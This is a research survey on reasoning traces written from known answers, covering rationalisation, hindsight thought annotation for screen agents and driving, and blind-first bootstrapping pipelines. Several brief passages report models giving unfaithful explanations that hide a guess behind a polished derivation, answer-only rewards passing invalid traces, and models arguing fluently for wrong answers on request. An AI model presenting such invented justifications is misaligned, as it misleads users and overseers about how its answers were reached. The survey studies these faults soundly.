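# Reasoning traces written from a known answer: rationalisation in training data and how thought bootstrapping counters it

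## Reasoning traces as training data

A reasoning trace is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives an answer. Developers train many models on such traces, often written by another model. Where a dataset already records the right answer, the easiest way to obtain a trace is to show the writing model that answer and ask for the steps that lead to it. The resulting steps may justify the answer without showing how to find it. This fault, called rationalisation, matters because the model trained on the trace will later have to work without the answer. One remedy, thought bootstrapping, has the writing model attempt the problem without seeing the answer, several times if necessary, and keeps an attempt that reaches the recorded answer. The problem arises in mathematics, in questions about images, and in agents that operate a computer through its screen.

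### How models learn from written steps

Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write intermediate steps before its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the steps can influence the answer. For the sum 624 + 259, a trace might work out each column and its carry before giving 883. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to add numbers of up to five digits with this column-by-column working. The model reached 89.5% accuracy, against 76.3% for a baseline trained on sums without the working, though the two training procedures also differed in other ways. Research on screen-operating agents calls the same kind of text a "thought". In the usual format, described in *WebSTAR* (2025), the agent receives a screenshot, writes a thought, and then issues an action such as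 a click at given coordinates.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to write traces. The developer continues training a general language model on worked examples, adjusting its parameters to make each example's trace and answer more probable given the question. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) join the trace and the action into one sequence and minimise its negative log-probability under the model. This objective does not distinguish reasoning steps that contribute to the answer from those that only read well. The trace also makes up most of the tokens, averaging 210 per step in their dataset, and they found that long traces can dominate the training loss and make the agent's clicks less accurate.

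In distillation, one model, the teacher, writes the traces and another, the student, trains on them. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tests how much the traces contribute. A student trained on a teacher's full traces completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, compared with 33.6% when the reasoning was removed from the training data. Cutting each block of reasoning off at 500 characters lowered the result to 31.0%, and at 250 characters to 26.8%, so training on truncated reasoning was worse than training on none. Truncation is a different fault from rationalisation, but the result suggests that students pick up the defects of the traces they imitate.

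Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no written traces. The model makes a group of attempts at a question, and a program compares each final answer with the recorded one. In the simplest version, an attempt earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning a model only on its own attempts that reached the right answer approximates this procedure, since attempts with a reward of 0 drop out of the update.

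This kind of reward depends only on the answer, not on the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measures how often correct answers come with invalid traces, using grade-school mathematics in which a program can verify every step. Among the model's correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems of 15 operations, 7.5% on problems of 20 and 31.6% on problems of 23. Screen tasks add another difficulty because several actions may be right when the dataset records only one. Yang and colleagues call a reward based on matching the recorded action partially verifiable, because a match shows that the agent's action was valid but a different action may also have been valid.

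### Why the reasoning is missing

Fine-tuning and distillation both need reasoning traces, and most datasets have none. CommonsenseQA, one of the datasets Zelikman and colleagues used, has 9,741 training questions, each with five options and a marked answer but no reasoning steps. People can write the steps by hand, but Zelikman and colleagues judged this too expensive to do for every problem of interest. Templates are cheaper, but they work only where someone already knows a general solution method or can devise reasonable rules of thumb.

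The gap in reasoning data for screen tasks comes from how people collect the data. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, recorded about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications and logged every click, drag and keystroke. Such a log contains the coordinates of a click but not the person's reason for clicking there, or even which element they were aiming at. Yang and colleagues counted the thought tokens in earlier web and mobile datasets and found none in MM-Mind2Web, GUIAct, AMEX or ScaleCUA, 11 per step in AndroidControl, and at most 85 in the collections whose makers had added reasoning.

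Training on recorded actions without reasoning works poorly. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 27,000 recorded tasks as pairs of screenshot and action, and these models completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Their full recipe reached 18.5% with a training set of the same size. It added long synthetic traces but also changed the history the model sees and the mix of other data, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the traces alone.

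The reasoning therefore has to come from another source, usually a language model that is given the recorded action. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the task, the history, the screenshot and the person's action, and reconstructed the thought behind the action. *EvoCUA* (2026) uses the same approach under the name "hindsight reasoning generation".

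### Notation

Let Q be the question, meaning everything the student model will have when it is in use. For a word problem, Q is the problem text; for a screen task, it is the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screenshot. A is the ground-truth answer or action in the dataset, and R is the reasoning trace. The dataset supplies pairs (Q, A), and a pipeline has to produce R. A model that attempts Q by itself also produces its own answer, Â, which may differ from A. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) likewise distinguishes a generated attempt, which contains whatever answer the model reached, from a training target, which always contains the verified answer.

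A pipeline can produce R in two ways:

- With A in view, it samples R from p(R | Q, A). The result is an answer-conditioned trace.
- Without A, it samples R and Â together from p(R, Â | Q). The result is an answer-blind trace.

The two prompts may differ only slightly. In the mathematics experiments in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the blind prompt contains the question and a request to reason step by step. The other prompt adds a correct solution and tells the model to solve the original question. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to write thoughts for an agent that operates a screen.

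The training set does not show how a trace was written. Both methods produce a triple (Q, R, A), and fine-tuning minimises −log p(R, A | Q) either way. Zelikman and colleagues gave their model the answer as a hint on problems it had failed, then removed the hint from the prompt before training on the result. The student must then learn to produce, from Q alone, text that its writer produced from Q and A. This difference is called the train-inference mismatch. It can also arise when the teacher sees a worked solution or the next screenshot. Anything the teacher sees that the student will lack is called privileged information.

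A trace is blind only if Q does not reveal A, and screenshots can easily reveal it. Wang and colleagues noticed that a frame from the moment of a click may show the pointer already on the correct button. They therefore search back from the start of the mouse movement for the last visibly different frame. For their evaluation, Nayak and colleagues use the frame halfway between one action and the next.

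### A running example

Suppose a person has a photograph open in GIMP, a free image editor, and the task is "Make this picture 800 pixels wide and keep all of it." With GIMP's Image menu open, the person clicks Scale Image, and the recording stores the click as a pair of coordinates. Here Q consists of the instruction, the earlier steps and the screenshot with the open menu, and A is the click.

A model that sees the click might write this:

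> The task is to make the picture 800 pixels wide. The Scale Image entry in the Image menu changes the size of a picture. Clicking it will open a dialog where I can enter the new width. I will click Scale Image.

Every sentence is true and the action is right. But the trace names Scale Image without having looked for it. With "Canvas Size" in place of "Scale Image" it would read just as smoothly, and that entry would cut the sides off the photograph. Compare a trace that gets to the click by reading the screen:

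> The title bar shows that the picture is 1920 by 1080, so it has to shrink. The open menu has four entries that might do it: Canvas Size, Print Size, Scale Image and Crop to Selection. Cropping or using a smaller canvas would cut off part of the picture, and I have to keep all of it. Print Size changes the measurements on paper, not the pixels. That leaves Scale Image, just below Print Size, so I will click it.

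Someone who had never seen the recording could follow these steps to the same entry. Their greater length alone doesn't show that the model worked without knowing the answer, since a model that knew it could also list the alternatives and dismiss them. Reading the traces is not enough to tell the two kinds apart, so *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes measures of anchoring.

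Real cases in published data are less tidy. Nayak and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thoughts for their recordings and print two tasks at length. One begins in Krita, a painting program, where the person moves the pointer to a tool about 22% of the way down the screen. The thought places the ellipse tool "typically" in the middle-lower part of the toolbar. A student model that followed this description would probably search too far down the screen.

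The other task asks for a logo with two geometric shapes, made in GIMP. The person has drawn one rectangle and moves the pointer to a spot on the canvas. According to the thought for this step, the existing selection is unsuitable and the pointer is moving to the Select menu, at the top of the window, to clear it. In the recording, the person then presses the mouse button and drags, and GIMP's status bar shows a new rectangle of 20 by 139 pixels. The person was almost certainly drawing the second shape. The model that wrote the thought had the exact coordinates and still gave a reason for a different action, so seeing the answer does not even guarantee a trace that fits it.

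### What overfitting means here

From here on, "overfitting" means that a student fits traces that depend on information it will lack, and as a result does well on familiar items and badly on new ones. In the GIMP example, a student that has seen many traces of the first sort learns to name a menu entry early and then give reasons for it. On tasks close to its training data, the name will often be right even though the student lacks the answer, because the wording of the task is enough to suggest the entry. In an unfamiliar editor, where the corresponding entry reads "Resample", the student has no habit of going through the menu, and it explains a wrong first guess just as confidently.

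Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. A teacher that could see the full solution wrote short traces with almost no words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and the student learned a style that "presupposes information unavailable at inference time". When training covered a narrow range of tasks, the student quickly improved on them. Performance on harder and unseen problems dropped by as much as 40%. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) raises the same concern about teachers that score a student's work token by token, because their targets may depend on information that the student cannot recover from the question.

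Memorising training items is a different failure from depending on A. A student that memorises has stored particular pairs, such as a photograph and its click, and makes mistakes when the details change. Developers reduce this risk by collecting more items and repeating each one less often. Neither step removes the dependence on A, which comes from how the traces were written and would persist even in a huge dataset that the student saw only once. An experiment by Kim and colleagues helps to separate the two failures. They fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without seeing the solution and the other with the solution in view. Memorising should have hurt both students about equally, but only the second lost much of its ability on mathematics benchmarks.

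Testing a model on items held back from the same dataset is the usual check for memorising, but it can also miss this kind of overfitting. The held-back items resemble the training items, so a model that guesses from the wording still tends to succeed. A fairer test uses problems or applications unlike those in the training data.

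## How pipelines write reasoning from a known answer

Pipelines that write reasoning from a known answer differ in how much information they give the model that writes it. They also differ in when they give it. Some provide it for every item, and others only after the model has failed without it. The best-known early design took the second approach, revealing the answer only after a failed attempt.

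### The Self-Taught Reasoner

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner of 2022, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and a handful of worked examples. For CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues used ten. One round runs as follows:

1. The prompt contains the worked examples and a new question. The model writes a trace and an answer Â without seeing A.
2. If Â equals A, the pipeline stores the question, the trace and the answer.
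3. If Â is wrong, the model tries again with A in the prompt as a hint. In CommonsenseQA the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option, and in word problems it is the final number in parentheses after the question.
4. The pipeline stores this second trace only if it also ends in A, and removes the hint from the stored question.
5. Fine-tuning on all the stored examples produces the model for the next round.

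Every round fine-tunes the original pretrained model afresh, which limits overfitting, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hint, a question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to training, so the model keeps practising what it can already do. Zelikman and colleagues also tried to reach the unsolved questions by sampling more at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. This produced worse models, because more of the correct answers followed from wrong reasoning. They also objected that ten samples take about ten times as long as one. Their test used a small model, and by 2026 some pipelines sampled repeatedly before they resorted to the known answer.

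These results are dated because they come from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems in the right-hand columns.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Training questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no traces | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without the hinted step | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
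| STaR with the hinted step | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 30.3% |

Most of the improvement over training on answers alone came from traces written without hints. Adding hints raised accuracy by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K, where the hinted version also trained for 12 more rounds. In the final CommonsenseQA model, hinted traces covered only 8.5% of the training questions. The model solved 78.2% without hints, compared with 69.7% for the version that never used them. Training on hinted traces may therefore have helped partly by enabling the model to solve more questions without hints in later rounds.

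The hint made a larger difference in addition, where it let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of having to master each length before improving at the next. With the hint, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. But addition is a favourable case, because the column method is fixed and a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total, so checking the total removes most bad traces. Zelikman and colleagues noted that this held less strongly for hinted traces. A model that has the total in its prompt can write it down even after faulty working.

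They also warned that hints can amplify bias in a dataset. If a marked answer rests on a stereotype, a model that would not have chosen it must write an argument for it. They left the question of when and why the hinted step improves learning to future work.

### Explaining an action after choosing it

The usual format for agents, a thought followed by an action, is called ReAct. In *ReAct Meets ActRe*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) put the action before the thought to help an agent explore. An agent that always reasons first tends to try the actions its own reasoning favours. A random action would lead it to explore something new, but would lack the reason that the training format requires.

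One pipeline uses a second model, with a prompt called ActRe, to write reasons for actions that have already been chosen. Suppose an agent in AlfWorld, a household simulated in text, has to find a mug and picks "open drawer 2" at random. The ActRe model receives the history and this action and writes a reason for it. The pipeline then puts the reason before the action, as though the agent had thought of it first, and the simulation continues. At the end of the task, the environment reports success or failure, and the pipeline keeps the successful attempts built this way.

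Yang and colleagues composed 40 such attempts for every AlfWorld training task that their agent had failed. The training set held a successful attempt for 82% of the training tasks before this step, 99% after one round and all of them after two. The agent's success rate on unseen household tasks rose from 86% to 96% over those two rounds. The later rounds also trained on failed attempts as negative examples, so this rise does not measure the quality of the explanations.

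ActRe explains a random action before anyone knows whether the action is good. The environment later tests the series of actions as a whole, but nothing tests the reasons ActRe gave.

UI-TARS, the screen-operating agent of January 2025, applied the same prompt to actions already known to be right. Qin and colleagues had recordings from their own annotators and from public datasets, which held about 145,000 recordings from phones and 6,400 from the web. For step n of a recording, a vision-language model (VLM) wrote the thought t from the screenshots o and the actions a:

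t_n = VLM(instruction, (o_1, t_1, a_1), …, (o_{n−1}, t_{n−1}, a_{n−1}), o_n, a_n)

The last term, a_n, is A, and everything before it belongs to Q, so each thought is a sample from p(R | Q, A). Each thought t_n then becomes part of the history for t_{n+1}, so later thoughts build on earlier ones that the model also generated from a known action.

Qin and colleagues prompted the model for deliberate reasoning: splitting the task into parts, keeping to the overall goal, recognising finished subtasks, testing possible actions and reflecting on failed steps. A model that already knows the next click can write all of this without deliberating. They warned that such thoughts may match the actions only "at a superficial level", and they added a second annotation stage in which an early version of the agent attempted the steps without being shown the known actions.

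### Recorded clicks in later screen agents

A prompt can hide the answer's influence. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* describes an example in the training of its agent, PC Agent-E, where the writing step is called "thought completion". Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the person's action and a screenshot with red marks where the person clicked or dragged. In the GIMP example, a mark would sit on the Scale Image entry. Claude was instructed not to mention the marks, because they "were not on the screen when you made the decision", and to write as if thinking before the action, without hindsight.

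These instructions keep the most obvious traces of the answer out of the text, but they cannot stop the answer from steering what Claude writes, because Claude does not have to search through the options when the correct one is already marked.

Thought completion alone brought a small gain. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed 14.9% of the 141 tasks in WindowsAgentArena-V2, a benchmark of Windows applications. After training on 312 human recordings with completed thoughts, it reached 17.2%, a difference of about three tasks. Claude then generated nine more decisions for each recorded step, each with its own thought. For these decisions, Claude was given the current screen and the history but not the person's action at that step. Training on the enlarged set raised the score to 36.0%.

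The blind thoughts may not account for the whole improvement, because the new set was also ten times as large and contained many more kinds of action. No experiment separated these causes. The comparison does show that the completed thoughts helped little when they were the only reasoning in the training set.

*EvoCUA* shows the writer more than the current action. Its "hindsight reasoning generation" treats the entire executed path as known future information and writes thoughts to explain it. A writer with the full GIMP recording would know that the person next types 800 into a width field and confirms, so it could justify the click by describing a dialog that has not yet opened. An experienced user might predict that dialog too, but a student in an unfamiliar program could not.

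EvoCUA uses hindsight traces only in its "cold start", a first stage of training on about 1,000 recordings that teaches the agent a layout for its thoughts. The agent learns to restate the goal at the first step, summarise what is visible, check its work and cite visual evidence before it declares the task finished. This stage raised the main 32-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld by 2.62 percentage points. That figure covers the whole stage, so the share due to hindsight is unknown. Later training on the agent's own successes and failures added another 8.24 points.

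A further experiment suggests that a strong model can do without the cold start. Three rounds of training on successful attempts without one improved a 72-billion-parameter model by 8.12 points, though with a million training samples. The researchers still recommend keeping the first stage light, because a heavy one often led to good scores on supervised measures but made the model harder to improve afterwards.

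### Driving decisions with the future in view

Like a screen recording, a driving log records what happened, such as a car slowing down, but not why. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 20,000 clips of unusual traffic situations such as roadworks. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated decisions using the camera views, the car's speed and other telemetry, the map, the route and the path the car went on to take. It wrote a description of the scene, a list of the critical objects, the decision and a reasoning trace.

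The procedure derives the decision, for example to slow down and keep the lane, from the future path, but requires the critical objects to come from past and present observations. This should prevent the model from citing a pedestrian who appears two seconds later, but the model can still pick whichever already visible object best fits a braking manoeuvre in the future path. Huang and colleagues call the results "future-grounded explanations" and say that these explanations do not recover the driver's intentions.

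Human experts reviewed each annotation in two stages. Before correction, they agreed with the model on 84.69% of the decision annotations. They checked the traces against the scene and the car's observed behaviour. This can catch a false statement or a reason that contradicts the action, but a plausible reason chosen to fit the action would probably pass.

Adding the decision annotations to the training data raised a driving model's planning score from 64.98 to 70.91 out of 100. The score combines safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded path. It is hard to credit the reasoning itself for this gain, because annotations of positions and distances, which don't explain any decision, produced almost the same score (70.64), and the planner did not write any reasoning when in use. A variant that wrote its reasoning before planning scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead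 of 0.2.

So the traces may have improved the model's perception of a scene without teaching it to reason towards a decision. Because the planner doesn't write out its reasoning in use, the experiment provides little evidence about students that must. Huang and colleagues list hindsight effects among the limitations that human review cannot remove.

### Answers only for the unsolved items

Some recent pipelines return to STaR's order and try blind first, with much stronger teachers. Xiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer*, needed reasoning traces for about 39,000 questions about images, covering mathematics, science, charts and diagrams. Two large models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote them in up to three passes:

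1. The teacher answers each question several times without seeing A. The pipeline keeps the shortest response whose final answer matches.
2. For questions still unsolved, the teacher tries again with a larger generation budget.
3. For those that remain, an optional "reverse-thinking pass" gives the teacher the answer and asks it to construct a coherent chain of reasoning back from it.

A program checks the final answer again after the third pass, and the stored example contains only the original question. These traces were used to train an ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison with the paper's own method, Privileged Tutoring Distillation, which did not train on them. The 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model averaged 59.3% across nine benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 68.8%. The fine-tuned model learned from both blind and answer-conditioned traces,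 so its weak result cannot be attributed to the third pass.

In *PhysFieldBench*, Ma, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a similar order on harder material. Their questions concern images of physical fields, such as the airflow around a car or the cloud pattern of a cyclone, and many ask which of two cases has the larger value of some quantity. The teacher, Qwen3.6-Plus, first attempted the training questions without seeing the answers. When too few of its traces for a question reached the right answer, the pipeline added traces written from the known answer. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote every retained trace into a fixed sequence of six stages, from visual observation to a final check against the question. This produced 1,012 training examples.

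Traces in both halves of this dataset may be unsound. The teacher scored 25.9 on the benchmark itself, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so it probably understood few of the fields well. With only two options, a blind attempt will often succeed by luck, and its trace may be no sounder than a rationalised one. The rewriting also gives both kinds of trace the same form, which makes them harder to tell apart.

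Ma and colleagues compared three ways of training one student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Eighteen kinds of task appeared in training and six did not.

| Training | Score on trained kinds of task | Score on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, 4,500 examples | 58.2 | 16.2 |
| Reasoning traces, 1,012 examples | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The traces transferred to new kinds of task better than bare answers did, even though some were written from a known answer and the trace set was less than a quarter the size of the answer set. A mixed set of traces can therefore be useful, particularly as preparation for reinforcement learning. A comparison with only the traces written without the answer would be needed to tell whether the answer-conditioned traces helped the student model, hurt it or had no effect.

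### What the writer sees, and when

The designs differ in two ways, set out below. The table includes the mathematics experiments by Kim and colleagues from the previous section because those experiments supply a full worked solution.

| Source | What the writer sees besides the question | When |
|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | The final answer | After one failed blind attempt |
| Xiang and colleagues | The final answer | After two failed rounds of blind sampling |
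| Ma and colleagues | The final answer | Where blind traces fell short |
| Yang and colleagues | An action picked at random | Whenever the agent explores |
| Qin and colleagues | The recorded action | At every step, in the first of two stages |
| *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* | The recorded action, marked on the screenshot | At every recorded step |
| Kim and colleagues | A worked solution | For every question |
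| *EvoCUA* | The whole executed path | At every step of the cold-start data |
| Huang and colleagues | The path the car went on to take | For every decision |

Showing a model a complete solution affects it much more than showing it only the final answer. Xiang and colleagues varied the context given to a single frozen model and measured the probabilities it assigned to each token of a student's responses. Adding the final answer to the question hardly changed those probabilities. Also adding a complete solution, which left the model little to work out, changed them a great deal and made the model's own responses much shorter. When given the complete solution, a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all 16 attempts on 62.0% of the hard questions it had failed in all 16 blind attempts.

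This finding may not mean that a bare answer is harmless in thought annotation. Xiang and colleagues' model had the answer in its context but still had a problem to solve, whereas UI-TARS and PC Agent-E explicitly prompt a model for the thinking behind a given click. A single click is also close to a complete solution, since no further steps separate it from the result.

Information about the future raises a separate problem because it can include facts that cannot be inferred from Q. A solver can work out a sum from its digits, but the current screen may not reveal what an unopened dialog will contain, and the current view of the road may not reveal how a car will move. If a trace relies on such a fact, the student has to guess it.

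The point at which a pipeline reveals the answer determines which items are at risk of rationalisation. A pipeline that always reveals the answer produces answer-conditioned traces even for easy steps, where a capable model would have found the right click alone. Revealing it only after the teacher fails produces fewer such traces, but all of them are for items the teacher could not solve. On those items, the teacher is least able to supply the missing step, and a student has the most to learn from good reasoning.

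### A trace for every item

Showing the answer can raise a pipeline's yield, the share of training items for which it obtains at least one accepted trace. STaR obtained traces for a quarter of the GSM8K training problems when the model attempted them without seeing the answer. An annotator that sees the recorded action can write something for every step of every recording, and Qin and colleagues added thoughts to all of theirs. Each step needs only one call to the writing model, so developers can predict the cost.

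A high yield also preserves the most valuable data. People record tasks in specialised software partly because current agents cannot do them. If a pipeline kept only the steps that a model could reproduce without seeing the answer, it would discard many of the demonstrations that go beyond the model's ability, and the student would train mainly on what its teacher could already do.

Reinforcement learning does not easily fill this gap. When every attempt at a question fails, all the attempts earn the same reward, so comparing them within the group gives the model nothing to learn from. Xiang and colleagues found that such groups dominated early training, and that only about a third of all groups mixed successes with failures. An answer-conditioned trace gives the student a target on questions where every attempt fails.

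In 2022, a known answer did not guarantee a trace. Even with hints, STaR had no accepted trace for about seven in ten GSM8K problems. Its model, GPT-J, often could not write a calculation that reached the answer given in its prompt, so checking the final answer still filtered out many of its failures. A stronger model can end on the supplied answer whether or not its steps lead there, so the same check removes very little. The pipeline will then deliver a fluent trace even for a problem that no available model can solve.

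## Justifying an answer and deriving it

A writer that knows the answer can still produce a real derivation. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) defends giving solutions to its teacher model by comparing the model to a human teacher, who knows the solution and can concentrate on explaining it well. A useful definition of rationalisation therefore has to exclude some answer-conditioned traces.

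### What makes a trace rationalised

A rationalised trace meets two conditions:

- The writer saw A and included at least one necessary step because it fits A.
- A solver who has only Q would find no reason for that step in the question or the earlier steps, and so would not get to A this way.

"Solver" means a person or model with the general knowledge that the student can be expected to have.

Take the question "Find a prime factor of 10,403", with the recorded answer 101. A model that has seen the answer might write:

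> A natural candidate is 101. Multiplying 101 by 103 gives 10,403, and 101 is prime. So 101 is a prime factor.

Another trace reaches the same answer differently:

> 10,403 is one less than 10,404, which is 102 squared. A square minus one is the product of the numbers on either side of the root, so 10,403 is 101 × 103. Since 101 is prime, it is a prime factor.

Both traces are correct, and the first is a complete proof, but it gives no reason for trying 101. A student that had learned the first style would have to guess at the factors of 19,043, while one that had learned the second could rewrite it as 138² − 1 and factor that into 137 × 139.

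*CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric that an AI judge uses to find a similar fault, an "answer-dependent shortcut". Examples include choosing a method because it leads to the supplied answer, checking only the supplied candidate, and using the answer in place of missing steps. The judge needs explicit evidence that the candidate came from outside. It would probably pass the first trace above, because the words "a natural candidate" hide where 101 came from, so counts based on this rubric are likely to be too low.

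Many recorded actions cannot be derived as strictly as a factorisation. In *Recon*, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) call any explanation written from a known action a rationalisation, which is broader than the definition above. They give the example of a café customer who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would suit water at least as well. "I like orange juice" is a better explanation because it accounts for the particular choice, though it may still be wrong about this customer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a plausible rationale does not identify the source of a decision.

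### False steps, polished proofs and backward reasoning

A false trace contains an error, but a rationalised trace may not. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) had a model give correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations to test whether an evaluator would notice. A careful checker can find the fault in such an explanation, but the first trace for 10,403 has no false statement to find. A trace can also be false without being rationalised, as when a model adds two numbers without seeing the total and forgets a carry.

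Polished proofs are a closer parallel, because mathematicians often publish only the argument that worked and leave out the attempts that led to it. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers on "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". In *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026), Gowers calls a proof motivated if its presentation makes clear where the ideas come from, and considers the shortage of such proofs a problem for AI systems trained on mathematical literature. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) traces the concept to George Pólya in 1949 and recommends it to people building mathematical datasets.

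Someone who writes a polished proof has found the idea and then left out the search, whereas the writer of a rationalised trace may never have had to find anything. But a student sees only the text, and both kinds of text can omit how to find the idea.

Reasoning backwards from a goal is legitimate when the goal is part of the question. In the GIMP example, an agent can start from "800 pixels wide", infer that it needs a dialog with a width field, and look for the menu entry that opens one. A question that begins "Prove that" also includes its conclusion. The rubric in *CoTranslator* therefore exempts backward reasoning that starts from the question's givens. It also exempts guessing a candidate answer from the problem and then proving it, and checking the supplied answer after a complete derivation.

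### Unfaithful accounts

A deployed model's explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes how that model reached its answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) looks for one such case, in which a model guesses during its internal reasoning and then gives the user what looks like a careful derivation. Unfaithfulness concerns the relation between a text and the model that wrote it, while rationalisation in training data also concerns what another model could do with the text.

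A trace can show a good derivation even if the model reached its answer another way, as an experiment in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model did not need it to arrive at the answer. To produce such reasoning, they put the correct answer in each prompt and trained the model to write the original reasoning, which a larger model had verified. The reasoning was post-hoc because the answer was already available, yet a reader could still follow it from the question to the answer, and the same text could serve as a good training trace for another model. Conversely, a student model that has learned to name a candidate answer early may depend on that candidate for its final answer, in which case its trace would be a faithful account of a poor method.

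### Hard cases

Some valid proofs contain a step that almost nobody would find unaided. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) calls such a step a "rabbit out of a hat". A clear example is setting an unknown to a specific value that nothing in the problem so far suggests, as the first trace above does with 101.

Whether a step seems motivated depends on what the solver already knows. The move from 10,403 to 102 squared is natural to someone familiar with differences of squares but mysterious to a beginner, so the same trace can be motivated for a strong student and unmotivated for a weak one. An unmotivated proof may still be worth training on, because the student can learn the trick and use it elsewhere, but it doesn't teach the student how to discover such tricks.

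The definition can also give identical traces different labels. If a model tried 101 on a lucky hunch, without seeing the answer, its trace would not count as rationalised, because the first condition concerns how the trace was produced. But a student trained on it would learn the same thing as from an identical rationalised trace. When the two conditions give different results, the second is the better guide to a trace's value as training data.

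Hiding the answer does not ensure an open-minded search either, because a model can evidently argue towards its own guess much as it would towards a supplied answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three small models favoured each option of a multiple-choice question before any reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident from the start, its traces on CommonsenseQA tended to be shorter, gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often supported its initial choice. Part of this pattern may arise because those questions were easy and needed less discussion.

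### Giving the writer a wrong answer

One way to test the definition is to replace A with a wrong answer and see whether the writer produces an equally fluent trace. If so, the fluency of the original trace was no evidence for its answer. The first GIMP trace fails this test, as swapping in "Canvas Size" showed. To defend "Canvas Size" in the second trace, a writer would have to drop or contradict the step that rules it out.

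A checker can catch a false step in arithmetic, but there is no equivalent check for a claim about a customer's thirst. For example, a trace that justifies 893 as the sum of 624 and 259 has to include the false step 2 + 5 + 1 = 9.

Several experiments have come close to this test. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers told models to argue for or against the plausibility of a given answer choice "no matter what". The rationales swayed the plausibility judgements of both people and models. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model wrote maximally persuasive rationales for wrong options, and the researchers deleted any self-correction. Models can therefore argue for wrong answers on request. However, these prompts demanded persuasion, and a model asked only for the thought behind a recorded click might be more willing to object.

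In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues tested ordinary answer-conditioned prompts by keeping each question, swapping the visible answer and having the model write the trace again. The change scored 0.903 on a measure based on shared content words but only 0.0012 on one that compares embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the new answer, because the paper gives no baseline for how much two traces written without any answer would differ in wording. A stricter test would supply right and wrong answers at random and have readers rate the traces without knowing which ones came from right answers.

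### Hiding the answer from the reader

The other test withholds the answer only from a reader, who checks whether the question and the earlier steps give a reason for each new step. A reader of the first trace for 10,403 would find no such reason for "a natural candidate is 101".

Peng and colleagues had two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate 500 traces from each method. In one pass, the judges saw only the question and the trace, and rated how well the trace stood on its own. Ordinary answer-conditioned traces averaged 4.4 from Claude and 3.6 from GPT-5.4. In another, the judges also saw the answer and rated how much it seemed to drive the trace, with higher scores meaning more dependence. These traces averaged 3.6 from Claude and 4.5 from GPT-5.4. So traces can look fairly self-contained and also strongly driven by the answer, although the judges disagreed by almost a point on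 both ratings. The judges rated whole traces, not single steps, and the published comparison has no answer-blind traces to show what a good score would be.

Zhu and colleagues used a more practical version. They generated four candidate traces from each known action, then gave a model the context and one trace at a time and had it reconstruct the action. They selected the trace that produced the closest reconstruction. Their data came from US Supreme Court hearings, Prime Minister's Questions in the UK Parliament, podcasts and Reddit, and the action was always what the person said or wrote next.

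Zhu and colleagues then used the selected traces as examples for a model that predicted what the same people would say in other conversations. With Qwen3-8B, its predictions beat those based on unselected traces in 54.7% of comparisons, not counting ties. With a judge from another model family, the figure was 52.1%, so the benefit was small. Reconstruction cannot show that every step is motivated, because a trace might help a model recover an action by hinting at it, even though Zhu and colleagues told the writer not to reveal it outright.

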